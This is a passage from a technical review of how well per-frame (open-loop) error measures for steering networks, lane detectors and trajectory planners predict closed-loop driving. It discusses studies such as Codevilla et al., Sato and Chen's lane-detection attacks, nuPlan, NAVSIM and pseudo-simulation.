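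The method can still be useful after a failure, when the matched reference angles can help a developer find the frame in which the steering first went wrong. A tester could also slide the window along every closed-loop run, including those that ended safely, to look for near misses. The results would be worth reading only if the false-alarm rate were low enough.

### Did the error reveal the failure or the corrupted image?

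The experiment has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. Every run that ended off the track had corrupted images, and every safe lap had clean ones. A measure that responded only to corruption would therefore have separated the two groups as well as one that responded to dangerous steering.

This could have happened in two ways. Corruption may change the network's steering without making it unsafe, for example if the wheels twitch from side to side while the car stays near the middle. It may also spoil the search for a reference angle. If the team compared the corrupted frames directly with clean training images, noise or fog could have led the search to a picture from further along the track. The tester would then see a large error even if the network had steered correctly. Stocco and colleagues report finding a match for every frame, but some image will always have the highest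 similarity score, so this doesn't prove that the matches were right.

Laps on which the car stayed on the track despite corrupted images would have shown what a high error indicates. If the error was high before failures but low on these laps, it would indicate danger, and if it was high in both cases, it would mostly indicate corruption. Milder versions of the same 18 corruptions would probably have produced such laps.

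### Corrupted images on a full-size car

Two years after the replication, Aich and colleagues still considered it unclear whether offline evaluation adequately reflects driving on the road. The closest later test of the 2023 result, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), includes the runs that the Donkey Car experiment lacked. It applied 72 artificial disturbances, at several levels of severity, to the cameras or laser scanners of a Volkswagen Passat. Some drives ended in failure, while others reached the end of the route.

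For the camera tests, the team used about 292,000 images from a single public street to train a steering network modelled on NVIDIA's DAVE-2. The street has parked cars and no lane markings. The open-loop test used a 128-second recording of ordinary driving, containing 3,840 images. The team compared the network's steering on each disturbed image with its steering on the clean version. This required no human reference, so differences in driving style couldn't cause false alarms. The team then applied the same disturbances to the live camera images while the network steered the car at 20 km/h.

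This is an open-loop test in the usual sense, because the recording came from normal driving and the tester didn't need to know where the car would fail. The agreement was much weaker than in 2023, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64) between the squared steering error and the failure rate. That is a little higher than the correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 between error and lane deviation in the Luxembourg data, though the measures differ.

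Individual disturbances show why the correlation was no higher. A filter that removes the coarse structure of the image caused an average squared error of only 0.10, but at the highest severity the car hit an obstacle after completing 96% of the route. Artificial raindrops caused an average error of 0.80, but the car finished the route at the highest severity. It also finished with histogram equalisation, a contrast adjustment that caused an error of 0.65. That error did reflect worse driving, since the steering was more jittery than in any other successful camera test, but there was no violation.

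The Passat's errors came from ordinary recorded frames, not from the last seconds before a failure, so corrupted images can change the steering a lot whether or not the car fails. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that corruption itself contributed to the high errors in the Donkey Car experiment.

The laser-scanner tests used a different kind of driving system, with separate modules for detecting obstacles and planning a path. In these tests, the correlation between lost detections and the failure rate was 0.40. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that open-loop results give only limited guidance about either system.

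They also report that none of the five camera settings with the largest squared errors were among the five with the highest failure rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results list one outcome for each disturbance at each severity. If the team calculated failure rates from these outcomes, many settings tie at 100% and the choice of a top five among them is arbitrary. Luck can also affect the outcome of a single run, since a car that clips a parked vehicle near the end of the route might have missed it on a second attempt.

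## Correlation studies of steering and lane-detection networks

The experiments with the Udacity networks, the Donkey Car and the Passat compared the results of one network at a time across scenarios or disturbances. A developer who has trained several networks wants to know whether the one with the smallest per-frame error also drives best. To find out, researchers measure the per-frame error and driving performance of many networks and calculate the correlation between the two.

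An error measure can be useful for choosing between networks but not for finding the roads on which a network drives badly. Suppose network A has errors of 1.0°, 1.2° and 1.4° on three roads and strays 40, 30 and 20 centimetres from the lane centre. Network B has errors of 2.0°, 2.2° and 2.4° on the same roads and strays 90, 80 and 70 centimetres. A developer who picks the network with the smaller errors gets the one that stays closer to the lane centre. But each network strays least on the road where its error is largest, so a tester who used the error to find dangerous roads would choose the wrong ones.

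### Forty-five steering networks in CARLA

In the best-known study of this kind, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer through a town in the CARLA simulator. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, such as "turn left at the next intersection". An autopilot with exact knowledge of the town supplied the training examples. It also supplied the throttle and brake values, so the networks controlled only the steering.

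The networks differed in their training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving), their depth and their training method. The team tested each one at 11 stages of training, giving up to 495 versions. Each version attempted 25 trips among other cars and pedestrians, and the main closed-loop measure was the share of trips it completed. The main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data.

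The open-loop test used two hours of the autopilot's driving, filmed by a forward-facing camera. The correlation between mean squared steering error and trip success was only −0.39, meaning that networks with larger errors tended to complete fewer trips. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success between networks.

This figure describes only half of the networks. For each plot, the team left out the half with the worst results on the open-loop metric, to concentrate on networks that performed well. That probably lowered the correlation, because networks early in training tend to have large errors and to drive badly. The choice makes sense for a developer comparing good candidates, but the excluded half differs from metric to metric, so the coefficients don't all describe the same networks.

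Completed trips are also an indirect measure of safety. Besides trip success, Codevilla and colleagues recorded the distance driven between infractions such as collisions and driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane. This distance had a correlation of 0.77 with trip success, but they report correlations between steering error and trip success only. The study therefore doesn't directly show how well steering error predicts violations.

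### Validation data from off-centre views

The correlation rose when the team changed the recording but still used squared error. Briefly pushing the autopilot's steering off course at random moments, so that the recording also showed it recovering, raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding images from two side cameras, which faced 30 degrees to the left and right, raised it to 0.77, which accounts for about 59% of the variation.

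Codevilla and colleagues conclude that a good network must predict the right action both on and off the expert's path. This fits the earlier calculation that frames recorded while a good driver is driving barely test whether a network steers back to the path. The side cameras probably test the response to a wrong heading more than to a wrong position, because they differ from the front camera mainly in the direction they face.

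The figure of 0.77 may partly reflect which networks the team left out. Some networks were trained only on front-camera images and probably made large errors on the side views. If so, many of them would have been in the discarded half, and the remaining comparison would mostly involve networks trained on side views.

Side cameras are the more practical of the two methods for a real car, because pushing the steering off course on a public road would be dangerous. Bojarski and colleagues had already used side cameras to collect training images.

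### Other ways to calculate the error

A developer may have only ordinary recordings from a front camera. Codevilla and colleagues therefore looked for a better formula to use on the same frames:

| Metric | What it measures | Size of correlation with trip success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average of the squared steering errors | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Average size of the steering errors | 0.61 |
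| Speed-weighted absolute error | The same, with each error multiplied by the car's speed | No improvement |
| Cumulative speed-weighted error | Size of the summed errors over several consecutive frames | No improvement |
| Quantised classification error | Share of frames in which the network and the expert differ on left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Share of frames in which the error is at least a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |

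For the quantised error, the tester picks a small angle and counts any steering within it as straight. For the thresholded relative error, the team later allowed an error of up to 0.1 times the expert's steering angle. If the expert steers at 10°, a prediction of 9.2° is close enough, because the error of 0.8° is less than 1°. If the expert steers at 0.5°, a prediction of 0.4° counts as a miss, because the error of 0.1° is more than 0.05°.

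At that fraction, the networks the team lists individually missed on at least 89% of frames. On a straight road the expert's angle is close to zero, so almost any prediction is a miss, and the differences between networks probably come mostly from bends. The team's tests on real dashboard videos also suggest that bends matter. Three networks chose between accelerating, braking, left and right, and their accuracy was about 90% on straight frames but only 32%, 49% and 51% on turns. Nobody drove a car with these networks, so the tests show only where their predictions differ. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) mentions a later finding consistent with this, that a balanced version of the mean absolute error correlated better with closed-loop driving than the plain one.

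Some of the gap between the correlations for squared and absolute error may come from the statistic used. The team used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Taking the square root of every network's squared error would change the 0.39 correlation without changing how the networks rank by error.

The failure of the cumulative error is the most surprising result, given that a constant steering error moves a car much further than one that keeps changing sign. With $v_i$ for the speed at frame $i$, the metric is

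$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\theta_{i+t}-\hat\theta_{i+t}\right)v_{i+t}\right|,$$

where $T$ sets how many frames to add up. Errors to the left and right cancel in the inner sum, while a lasting bias builds up. Codevilla and colleagues expected this to approximate how far the car would drift from the expert's path.

It may have failed to help for at least two reasons. In the bicycle model, steering multiplied by speed gives the rate at which the heading changes, so the inner sum approximates the error in heading, not position. The metric also treats the car as if the network never steered back, so a network with a constant bias and a strong correction gets a poor score even though it would stay in its lane.

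In *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026) used a vehicle model to convert a network's predicted steering, throttle and brake values into a path. They did the same with the expert's values and measured the distance between the two paths. For driving networks in CARLA, this distance correlated with success rate at least as strongly as steering error did. The correlations were weaker in towns with multi-lane roads.

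Their vehicle model calculates the car's position, which may explain the difference from the 2018 result. It also includes speed changes, which Codevilla and colleagues left to the autopilot. However, the method uses recorded frames, so it cannot test how the network would respond once the car had left the expert's path.

### Similar errors, different drivers

Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One was trained on the front camera to minimize squared error. It could drive straight for a while but crashed in every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other was trained on three cameras to minimize absolute error, and it completed most trips. Plots of their predictions looked much alike, except that the first network made one large mistake in a turn. Such a mistake lasts for a few frames, so it hardly changes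 the average error over hours of driving.

The team also imitated the choices a developer makes when tuning a network. They varied one property at a time, such as the amount of training data, and checked whether the version with the lowest error also drove best. Six properties and two towns gave 12 comparisons. The version with the lowest squared error drove best in six of them, and the version with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10.

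Across the 12 choices, squared error did little better than chance at picking the version that drove best. Each choice was between two, three or four versions, and sometimes two tied for best, so picking at random would have been right nearly five times on average. In one case from the first town, the version with the lowest squared error completed 76% of its trips, while a version with twice that error completed 92%.

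Each version drove only 25 trips, so chance also affects which one ranks as the best driver. The gap between 76% and 92% is four trips. One of the two wrong choices by thresholded relative error depended on a single trip, since the version it picked completed one of its 25 trips and the best completed two. The same networks appear in several comparisons, so the 12 choices are not independent. The result favours thresholded relative error, but a repeat with more trips could change the number of correct choices.

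Later systems, including planners, show the same problem. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a planner that made fewer open-loop errors than an improved version but drove far worse. Goff et al. (2025) compared three driving policies, and the one with the lowest error on recorded drives was the worst at keeping to its lane in a simulator. That policy was trained only on recordings. Its error was 0.361, and it passed five of 24 lane-centring tests. The other two, whose training included driving in simulators, had errors of 0.369 and 0.394 and passed all 24 tests.

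*Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driving software openpilot. Among related variants, longer training on recordings produced the lowest open-loop error but added the most at-fault failures.

### The standard accuracy test for lane detectors

The standard test for lane detectors comes from a 2017 competition run by the company TuSimple. People mark the lines by hand, and accuracy is the share of sampled points where the detector's line lies within 20 pixels of the marked one. A second measure, the F1 score, combines the share of detected lines that are correct with the share of marked lines that the detector finds. A line counts as correct if its accuracy is above 85%.

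Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, point out that neither measure depends on what the car would do. A line that runs parallel to the real one can be more than 20 pixels off and still let the car stay in its lane. Points far ahead count as much as points just in front of the car, although they matter less for steering. An error in a neighbouring lane counts as much as one in the car's own lane.

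One study tested four lane detectors of different designs. LaneATT had the highest accuracy on ordinary TuSimple images (94%), and PolyLaneNet, which fits a smooth curve to each line, had the lowest (72%). For the closed-loop test, the study connected each detector to openpilot's steering controller and adjusted recorded images from 20 highway drives to match the simulated car's path. A run failed if the car moved more than 73.5 centimetres off course within 2.5 seconds, which is far enough for a car in the middle of the lane to touch the lane line.

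The order was then almost reversed. PolyLaneNet failed on 5% of ordinary drives, and the other three failed on 20–30%. Sato and Chen also tested adversarial attacks, which are patterns on the road surface designed to mislead a detector. One type of road patch pushed the car off course in the intended direction in 48% of runs with PolyLaneNet and 78% with LaneATT.

These figures are weaker evidence against the accuracy measure than they seem. The 5% is one drive out of 20. The accuracy results also came from a different set of images, which tend to be brighter and have clearer lines. Highways are mostly straight, which probably helped PolyLaneNet, since its curves tend towards straight lines.

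### Deviation in metres and the sign of the correlation

The same two researchers later measured accuracy and driving on the same roads for *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*. They marked the lane lines in 100 highway scenes, each lasting one second, and simulated the car's path through every scene with each detector. Their closed-loop measure was the largest distance from the lane centre during that second. They repeated this with adversarial patches on the road:

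| Detector | Accuracy, no patch | Largest deviation, no patch | Accuracy, with patch | Largest deviation, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without patches, PolyLaneNet is 15 percentage points less accurate than SCNN but drives just as well. All four detectors keep the car within about 20 centimetres of the centre on average, so their driving differs too little for accuracy to predict. With patches, their driving differs a lot, and PolyLaneNet keeps the car closest to the centre despite having the second-lowest accuracy and the lowest F1 score.

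The study also gives correlations, but these concern the scenario question from the start of this section, since they are calculated across the 100 scenes separately for each detector. Without patches, deviation had a correlation of −0.57 to −0.65 with accuracy and −0.55 to −0.60 with F1 score. Sato and Chen interpret these negative values as a sign that higher accuracy may have made driving worse.

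The correlations of around −0.6 between accuracy and deviation mean that the car stayed closer to the centre in scenes where the detector was more accurate. They are negative because a larger value is better for accuracy, while a smaller value is better for deviation, which is a distance in metres. If accuracy were a perfect guide to driving, the correlation would be −1. In the same study, the detectors' errors were also measured as distances on the road, where smaller is better. These errors correlated positively with deviation, which confirms this reading.

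An experiment in the study's appendix also contradicts the idea that higher accuracy made driving worse. The researchers trained the detectors further on 100 other scenes from the same source as the test scenes. PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and its average largest deviation without patches fell from 20 to 13 centimetres. LaneATT's accuracy rose from 89% to 93%, and its deviation fell from 21 to 14 centimetres. The other two detectors barely changed on either measure. PolyLaneNet also lost its lead on the patched roads, where its deviation rose to 54 centimetres, against 52 for SCNN.

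The study does support a narrower criticism of the standard measures. On patched roads, the correlation between accuracy and deviation was between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy was a poor predictor of which attacks would move the car furthest. The comparison without patches also covers only small deviations, not violations. The average deviation was 20 centimetres, far below the 73.5 centimetres that the 2021 study required for a failure, and one second leaves little time for an error to build up.

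### Simulating the effect of one frame

Closed-loop simulation is too slow to repeat constantly while a network trains. The researchers therefore proposed a per-frame substitute, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD):

1. The detector finds the lines in one recorded frame, and the controller steers the simulated car for one time step on that basis.
2. For the following steps, the controller follows the true lane centre, so the simulation needs no more images.
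3. The tester takes the car's largest deviation from the centre and divides it by the number of steps.

PSLD measures how far an error in one frame moves the car if the car is steered correctly afterwards, much as the quantity $u$ in the DAgger bound measures the loss caused by one wrong action. Unlike a pixel error, PSLD counts a misplaced line only to the extent that it affects the steering.

On roads without patches, PSLD correlated with the closed-loop deviation at 0.93 for SCNN, 0.54 for UltraFast, 0.49 for PolyLaneNet and 0.38 for LaneATT. The average is 0.59 and depends heavily on SCNN. Ordinary accuracy on the same scenes has an average correlation of 0.60, ignoring the sign, so PSLD has no overall advantage there.

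On patched roads, PSLD correlated with the deviation at between 0.93 and 0.97, far better than accuracy did. Because the attack had moved the car, the researchers first simulated its path and then calculated PSLD from the images along that path instead of the original recordings. A tester who does this has already run the closed-loop test. Each calculation probably also started from a position that included the car's earlier drift, which would raise the correlation. Stocco and colleagues similarly found that per-frame error predicted failures well on images from the network's own drive.

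### Attacks that change the steering but don't move the car

Many attack studies report only the change in a network's output. *UniAda* (2026), for example, reports an average steering error of 25.6° for one network on simulated videos. An error of that size in every frame would take most cars off the road, but only if the wheels followed the network's output.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adversarial patches that change a network's predictions also change how the car drives. The study used three complete driving systems from a public CARLA competition and placed patches at two locations in a simulated town. Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three systems. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane failed at first, even though they changed the direction the networks predicted.

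In TCP and NEAT, the two systems whose steering the team describes in detail, other parts of the software overrode the network. If the network's prediction points too far from the next GPS point on the route, a rule in both systems steers the car towards that point instead. When the team replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn, the car still stayed in its lane. With the rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still drove correctly, probably because of its steering controller.

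An open-loop test of the network would have raised a false alarm here, since the output was badly wrong but the car was safe. The closed-loop test correctly passed the whole system, but that pass isn't evidence that the network withstands the attack, and it may not hold for a car with less exact route information than the simulator provides. Wong and colleagues tried only two locations, so their results show that this protection can work but not how often it does.

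Even without an attack, the default controller in the Bench2Drive benchmark often replaces a planner's steering with the angle towards the next route point, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). This hides the planner's accumulating errors and can suppress a swerve around an obstacle. The paper recommends that the controller never overwrite the planner's steering.

Closed-loop attack tests need a baseline as well, because a car can drift without an attack. Sato and Chen measured deviation from the path the car took without the attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) uses a similar rule for driving models that reason in words. It subtracts the deviation in an undisturbed run and counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. This rule excludes momentary jumps but still detects a serious failure in a run that is otherwise calm.

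### Corrupted images and collisions on recorded data

Testers can also compare per-frame and closed-loop results under noise, blur and bad weather. The Passat experiment ran both tests on the same steering network, but Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, used a different network for each. Their per-frame test used a network that labelled each pixel as road, vehicle and so on, while a version of DAVE-2 drove on 10 simulated roads in the closed-loop test.

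The two sets of results are only weakly related. One type of noise reduced the overlap between predicted and true labels from 0.66 to 0.50, but DAVE-2 still completed every drive in the Udacity simulator. Artificial snow barely changed the overlap, which was 0.64, but DAVE-2 completed only 30% of its drives. Across the 31 corruptions with results for both, the correlation between overlap and success in that simulator works out at about 0.09. This is only suggestive, because a corruption can affect one network and not the other. The team's tool, which *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes in more detail, can apply the same corruptions in both kinds of test, so a later experiment could use the same network for both.

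Some recent robustness studies calculate collision rates from recorded data. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a collision rate and the average distance between planned and recorded paths. Severe darkness raised the distance from 0.39 to 0.91 metres and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.46%. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same two measures for planners that adapt to noisy images while they run. For one planner, adaptation reversed 15.0% of the loss in distance accuracy and 28.6% of the increase in collisions. In these tests, a collision means that the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user. The planner's output never moves the car, so the collision rate is an open-loop result and, like the distance, can miss accumulated errors.

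## Correlation studies of trajectory planners

A planner's displacement error is the per-frame distance between its path and the human driver's. Studies of planners, like those of steering networks, test whether the model with the smallest error also drives best. They have also produced other open-loop scores that predict closed-loop driving much better than displacement error does.

### Displacement error

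Let $p_t$ be the car's recorded position at waypoint $t$, $\hat p_t$ the planned position and $H$ the number of waypoints. The average and final displacement errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left\|\hat p_t-p_t\right\|, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \left\|\hat p_H-p_H\right\|.$$

Suppose the human drives at 15 metres per second and the planner follows the same path at 14. After eight seconds the planned position is 8 metres behind the recorded one, an error of more than two lane widths, although the plan may be safe. Suppose instead that the human stops one metre behind a parked lorry and the planner stops 1.5 metres further on. The final error is only 1.5 metres, but the car hits the lorry.

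A planner can also get a low displacement error without information about the road. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, consist of simple straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion matched the best displacement errors on that dataset, though it could not detect pedestrians.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

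The nuPlan benchmark gives each planner one open-loop score and two closed-loop scores, all from 0 to 100. The open-loop score combines errors in position and heading over eight seconds, and it drops to zero for a scenario if the error is too large. According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, heading errors count twice as much as position errors. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations, one with replayed traffic and one with traffic that reacts.

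*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 scenarios. Every planner received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so perception errors did not affect the results.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
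|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Neural network | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | Neural network | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Neural network | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Open | Small neural network | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and a network | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 80 | 94 |

Among the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reactive traffic is −0.77. The planners that best forecast the human's path tended to drive worst. Six planners is a small sample, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the four neural networks and the two rule-based planners.

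A test with one planner is more convincing. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than 20 years old. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration with the formula

$$\dot v = a\,\bigl[1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\bigr],$$

where $v$ is the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $s^*$ the safety margin, $a$ the acceleration limit and $\delta$ a fixed exponent. When Dauner and colleagues reduced $a$ from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, the open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. A single setting had moved the two scores in opposite directions.

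PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner in the table, yet its only inputs were the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other vehicles, so it can't brake for them. Its errors also accumulate in closed loop, and in one example it leaves the road.

PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths by combining five speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds and chooses the one with the highest score. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so its closed-loop score of 92 is partly due to choosing paths by criteria similar to those the benchmark uses to grade them. IDM has no such advantage, but it still scored higher in closed loop than every network.

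The closed-loop score is an imperfect standard too. With reactive traffic, the human driver's recorded path scores only 80, 12 points below PDM-Closed. This is weak evidence of bad driving, because the simulated cars no longer behave as they did during the recording and the controller sometimes drifts off the path.

### A better forecast with the same driving

PDM-Hybrid uses the path from PDM-Closed for the first two seconds and a small network to adjust the rest. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left both closed-loop scores unchanged. The adjusted waypoints never affect the car because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan before the planner replaces it.

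Dauner and colleagues also changed the time at which the network's adjustments begin:

| Adjustments begin after | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 87 | 58 |
| 2 seconds | 84 | 92 |
| 2.5 seconds | 84 | 92 |
| 3 seconds | 72 | 92 |

When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose by three points and the closed-loop score fell by 34. An early version of the hybrid won nuPlan's 2023 competition, which averaged the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores.

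The hybrid also shows that a planner can both forecast and drive well. Adding it to the six planners above more than halves the negative correlation. Dauner and colleagues suggest measuring displacement only over the short period that matters for driving, such as two seconds. That would exclude the waypoints the controller doesn't use, but the test would still use only views from the human's path.

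### NAVSIM: simulating one four-second plan

NAVSIM keeps the recorded images of an open-loop test but replaces the comparison with the human's path:

1. The planner receives real sensor data from one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds.
2. A controller and a bicycle model move a simulated car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second. The planner gets no new images and can't change its plan.
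3. The other road users move as they did in the recording.
4. The software scores the resulting drive.

The score is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

NC ("no at-fault collision") is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures the car's progress as a share of the progress PDM-Closed would safely make from the same position. TTC is 0 if the time to collision falls below a limit, and C measures comfort.

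A comfortable drive that keeps its distance and makes 80% of the reference progress scores 0.92. With the same progress and comfort, the score falls to 0.50 if the car gets too close to another vehicle, and to zero if it hits that vehicle. A car that stays where it is, without causing danger or discomfort, scores 7/12, or 0.58.

The benchmark score is the average of the individual scene scores, usually given as a percentage. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that applying the formula to a planner's average NC, DAC and other values gives a different result. If a planner drives perfectly in one of two scenes but collides and leaves the road in the other, its average score is 0.50. Its average NC and DAC are also 0.50 each, and multiplying them gives 0.25.

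To exclude scenes that were too easy, NAVSIM removed those in which a car that kept a constant speed and direction scored more than 80%. It also removed scenes in which the human driver scored less than 80%. The constant-speed car's score fell from 79% on the full recordings to 22% on the remaining scenes, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%.

NAVSIM compared its score with closed-loop driving by running 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 nuPlan scenarios. The NAVSIM score correlated better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's displacement-based score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. The correlation was higher when the closed-loop test lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, and when the planners replanned twice a second instead of ten times. Both changes reduce the number of times a planner responds to the results of its own driving,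 and an open-loop test can't measure those responses.

Part of this agreement comes from how the score was designed, because *NAVSIM* describes it as a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. A tester interested in safety would also want to know how well *NAVSIM*'s score predicts the number of collisions.

NAVSIM's developers warn that a high score on it doesn't always mean a high closed-loop score, and they recommend using CARLA as well. *BLUE* (2026) uses three CARLA benchmarks alongside NAVSIM, which does not model compounding errors, to test a vision-language-action model. This type of network combines images and language to produce driving actions. Closed-loop results matter for such models because better language doesn't necessarily mean better driving. Guan and colleagues find that earlier surveys of these models put less emphasis on whether language improves closed-loop planning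 or only the model's answers and explanations.

### Pseudo-simulation: adding views from off the human's path

A planner in the original NAVSIM always starts where the human driver was, so the test doesn't show whether the planner can recover from a mistake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* adds artificial views from other positions. It generates them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs that software can draw from a new viewpoint. The positions surround the point that the human reached after four seconds, every half metre up to two metres to each side and every five metres along the road. All the views are generated before any planner is tested, so the test needs no image generation.

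In the first stage, the planner starts from the recorded view and gets a score $s_1$ for its four-second plan. In the second, it makes a new plan from each artificial view and gets a score $s_2^i$ for each. The final score is

$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat w^i=\frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x^i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x^i$ is the starting point of view $i$ and $\hat x$ is the point that the car reached in the first stage. With the default $\sigma^2$ of 0.1 and distances in metres, a view half a metre from that point gets 29% of the weight of a view exactly on it. A view one metre away gets less than 1%. The second stage therefore mostly tests the planner on the situation that its own first plan would lead to.

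The developers compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in eight-second closed-loop simulations on nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89 for the two-stage score and 0.83 for the one-stage score, so they account for about 79% and 69% of the variation in closed-loop results, respectively. Average displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with closed-loop results. The two-stage test called each planner 13 times per scenario on average, compared with 80 times in closed loop. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with only a quarter of the artificial views.

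The improvement supports Codevilla and colleagues' finding that off-centre views make steering error more informative. But the 83 planners are variants of a few basic types, so they provide less evidence than 83 unrelated planners would. They also received exact positions instead of images, so the correlation doesn't test the artificial views.

The developers checked those views with a camera-based planner. It scored 62.3 on the real images from the recorded viewpoints and 61.0 on artificial versions of those images. Its score fell to 44.2 at the off-path viewpoints. The artificial look of the images therefore made little difference, and most of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar positions.

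Off-path views are difficult for the best planners too. *Driving on Registers* (2026) introduced DrivoR, one of the top entries on the pseudo-simulation leaderboard in March 2026. Its collision score fell from 99.1 on the recorded views to 92.3 on the artificial ones, and its lane-keeping score fell from 94.8 to 56.0.

The two-stage test gives a planner one chance to recover, while a closed-loop drive can have hundreds of planning steps. The developers also say they have not shown that the test's results correlate with driving on real roads. Preparing the artificial views takes one to two hours of computing per scene.

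### NAVSIM scores and driving in Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues looked for the same relationship on a different closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive. They collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies route completion by penalties for infractions.

They first compared displacement error with the driving score for seven planners and reported a rank correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant. The seven pairs of values they list give −0.14. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, with an error of 0.92 metres.

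With only seven planners, a correlation of −0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.7, so it doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The near-zero correlation across 83 planners on nuPlan is better evidence against displacement error.

The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision score (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving score | Success rate |
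|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70.0% |

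With eight planners, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same planner differ by around five points, which is more than the gap between several neighbouring planners in the table. The planners also use different sensors and training data. NAVSIM uses real images and Bench2Drive uses simulated images from CARLA, so a planner's two results probably come from separately trained versions. The correlation therefore reflects planning methods more than individual networks.

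Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83), followed by staying in the drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding collisions (0.45). The eight collision scores span only 1.7 points, and six of them lie between 98.1 and 98.6. When NAVSIM's developers trained one planner three times with different random starting values, its collision score varied by 0.3 points. Much of the ranking by collision score could therefore be chance, so the weaker correlation does not show that avoiding collisions matters little for safe driving.

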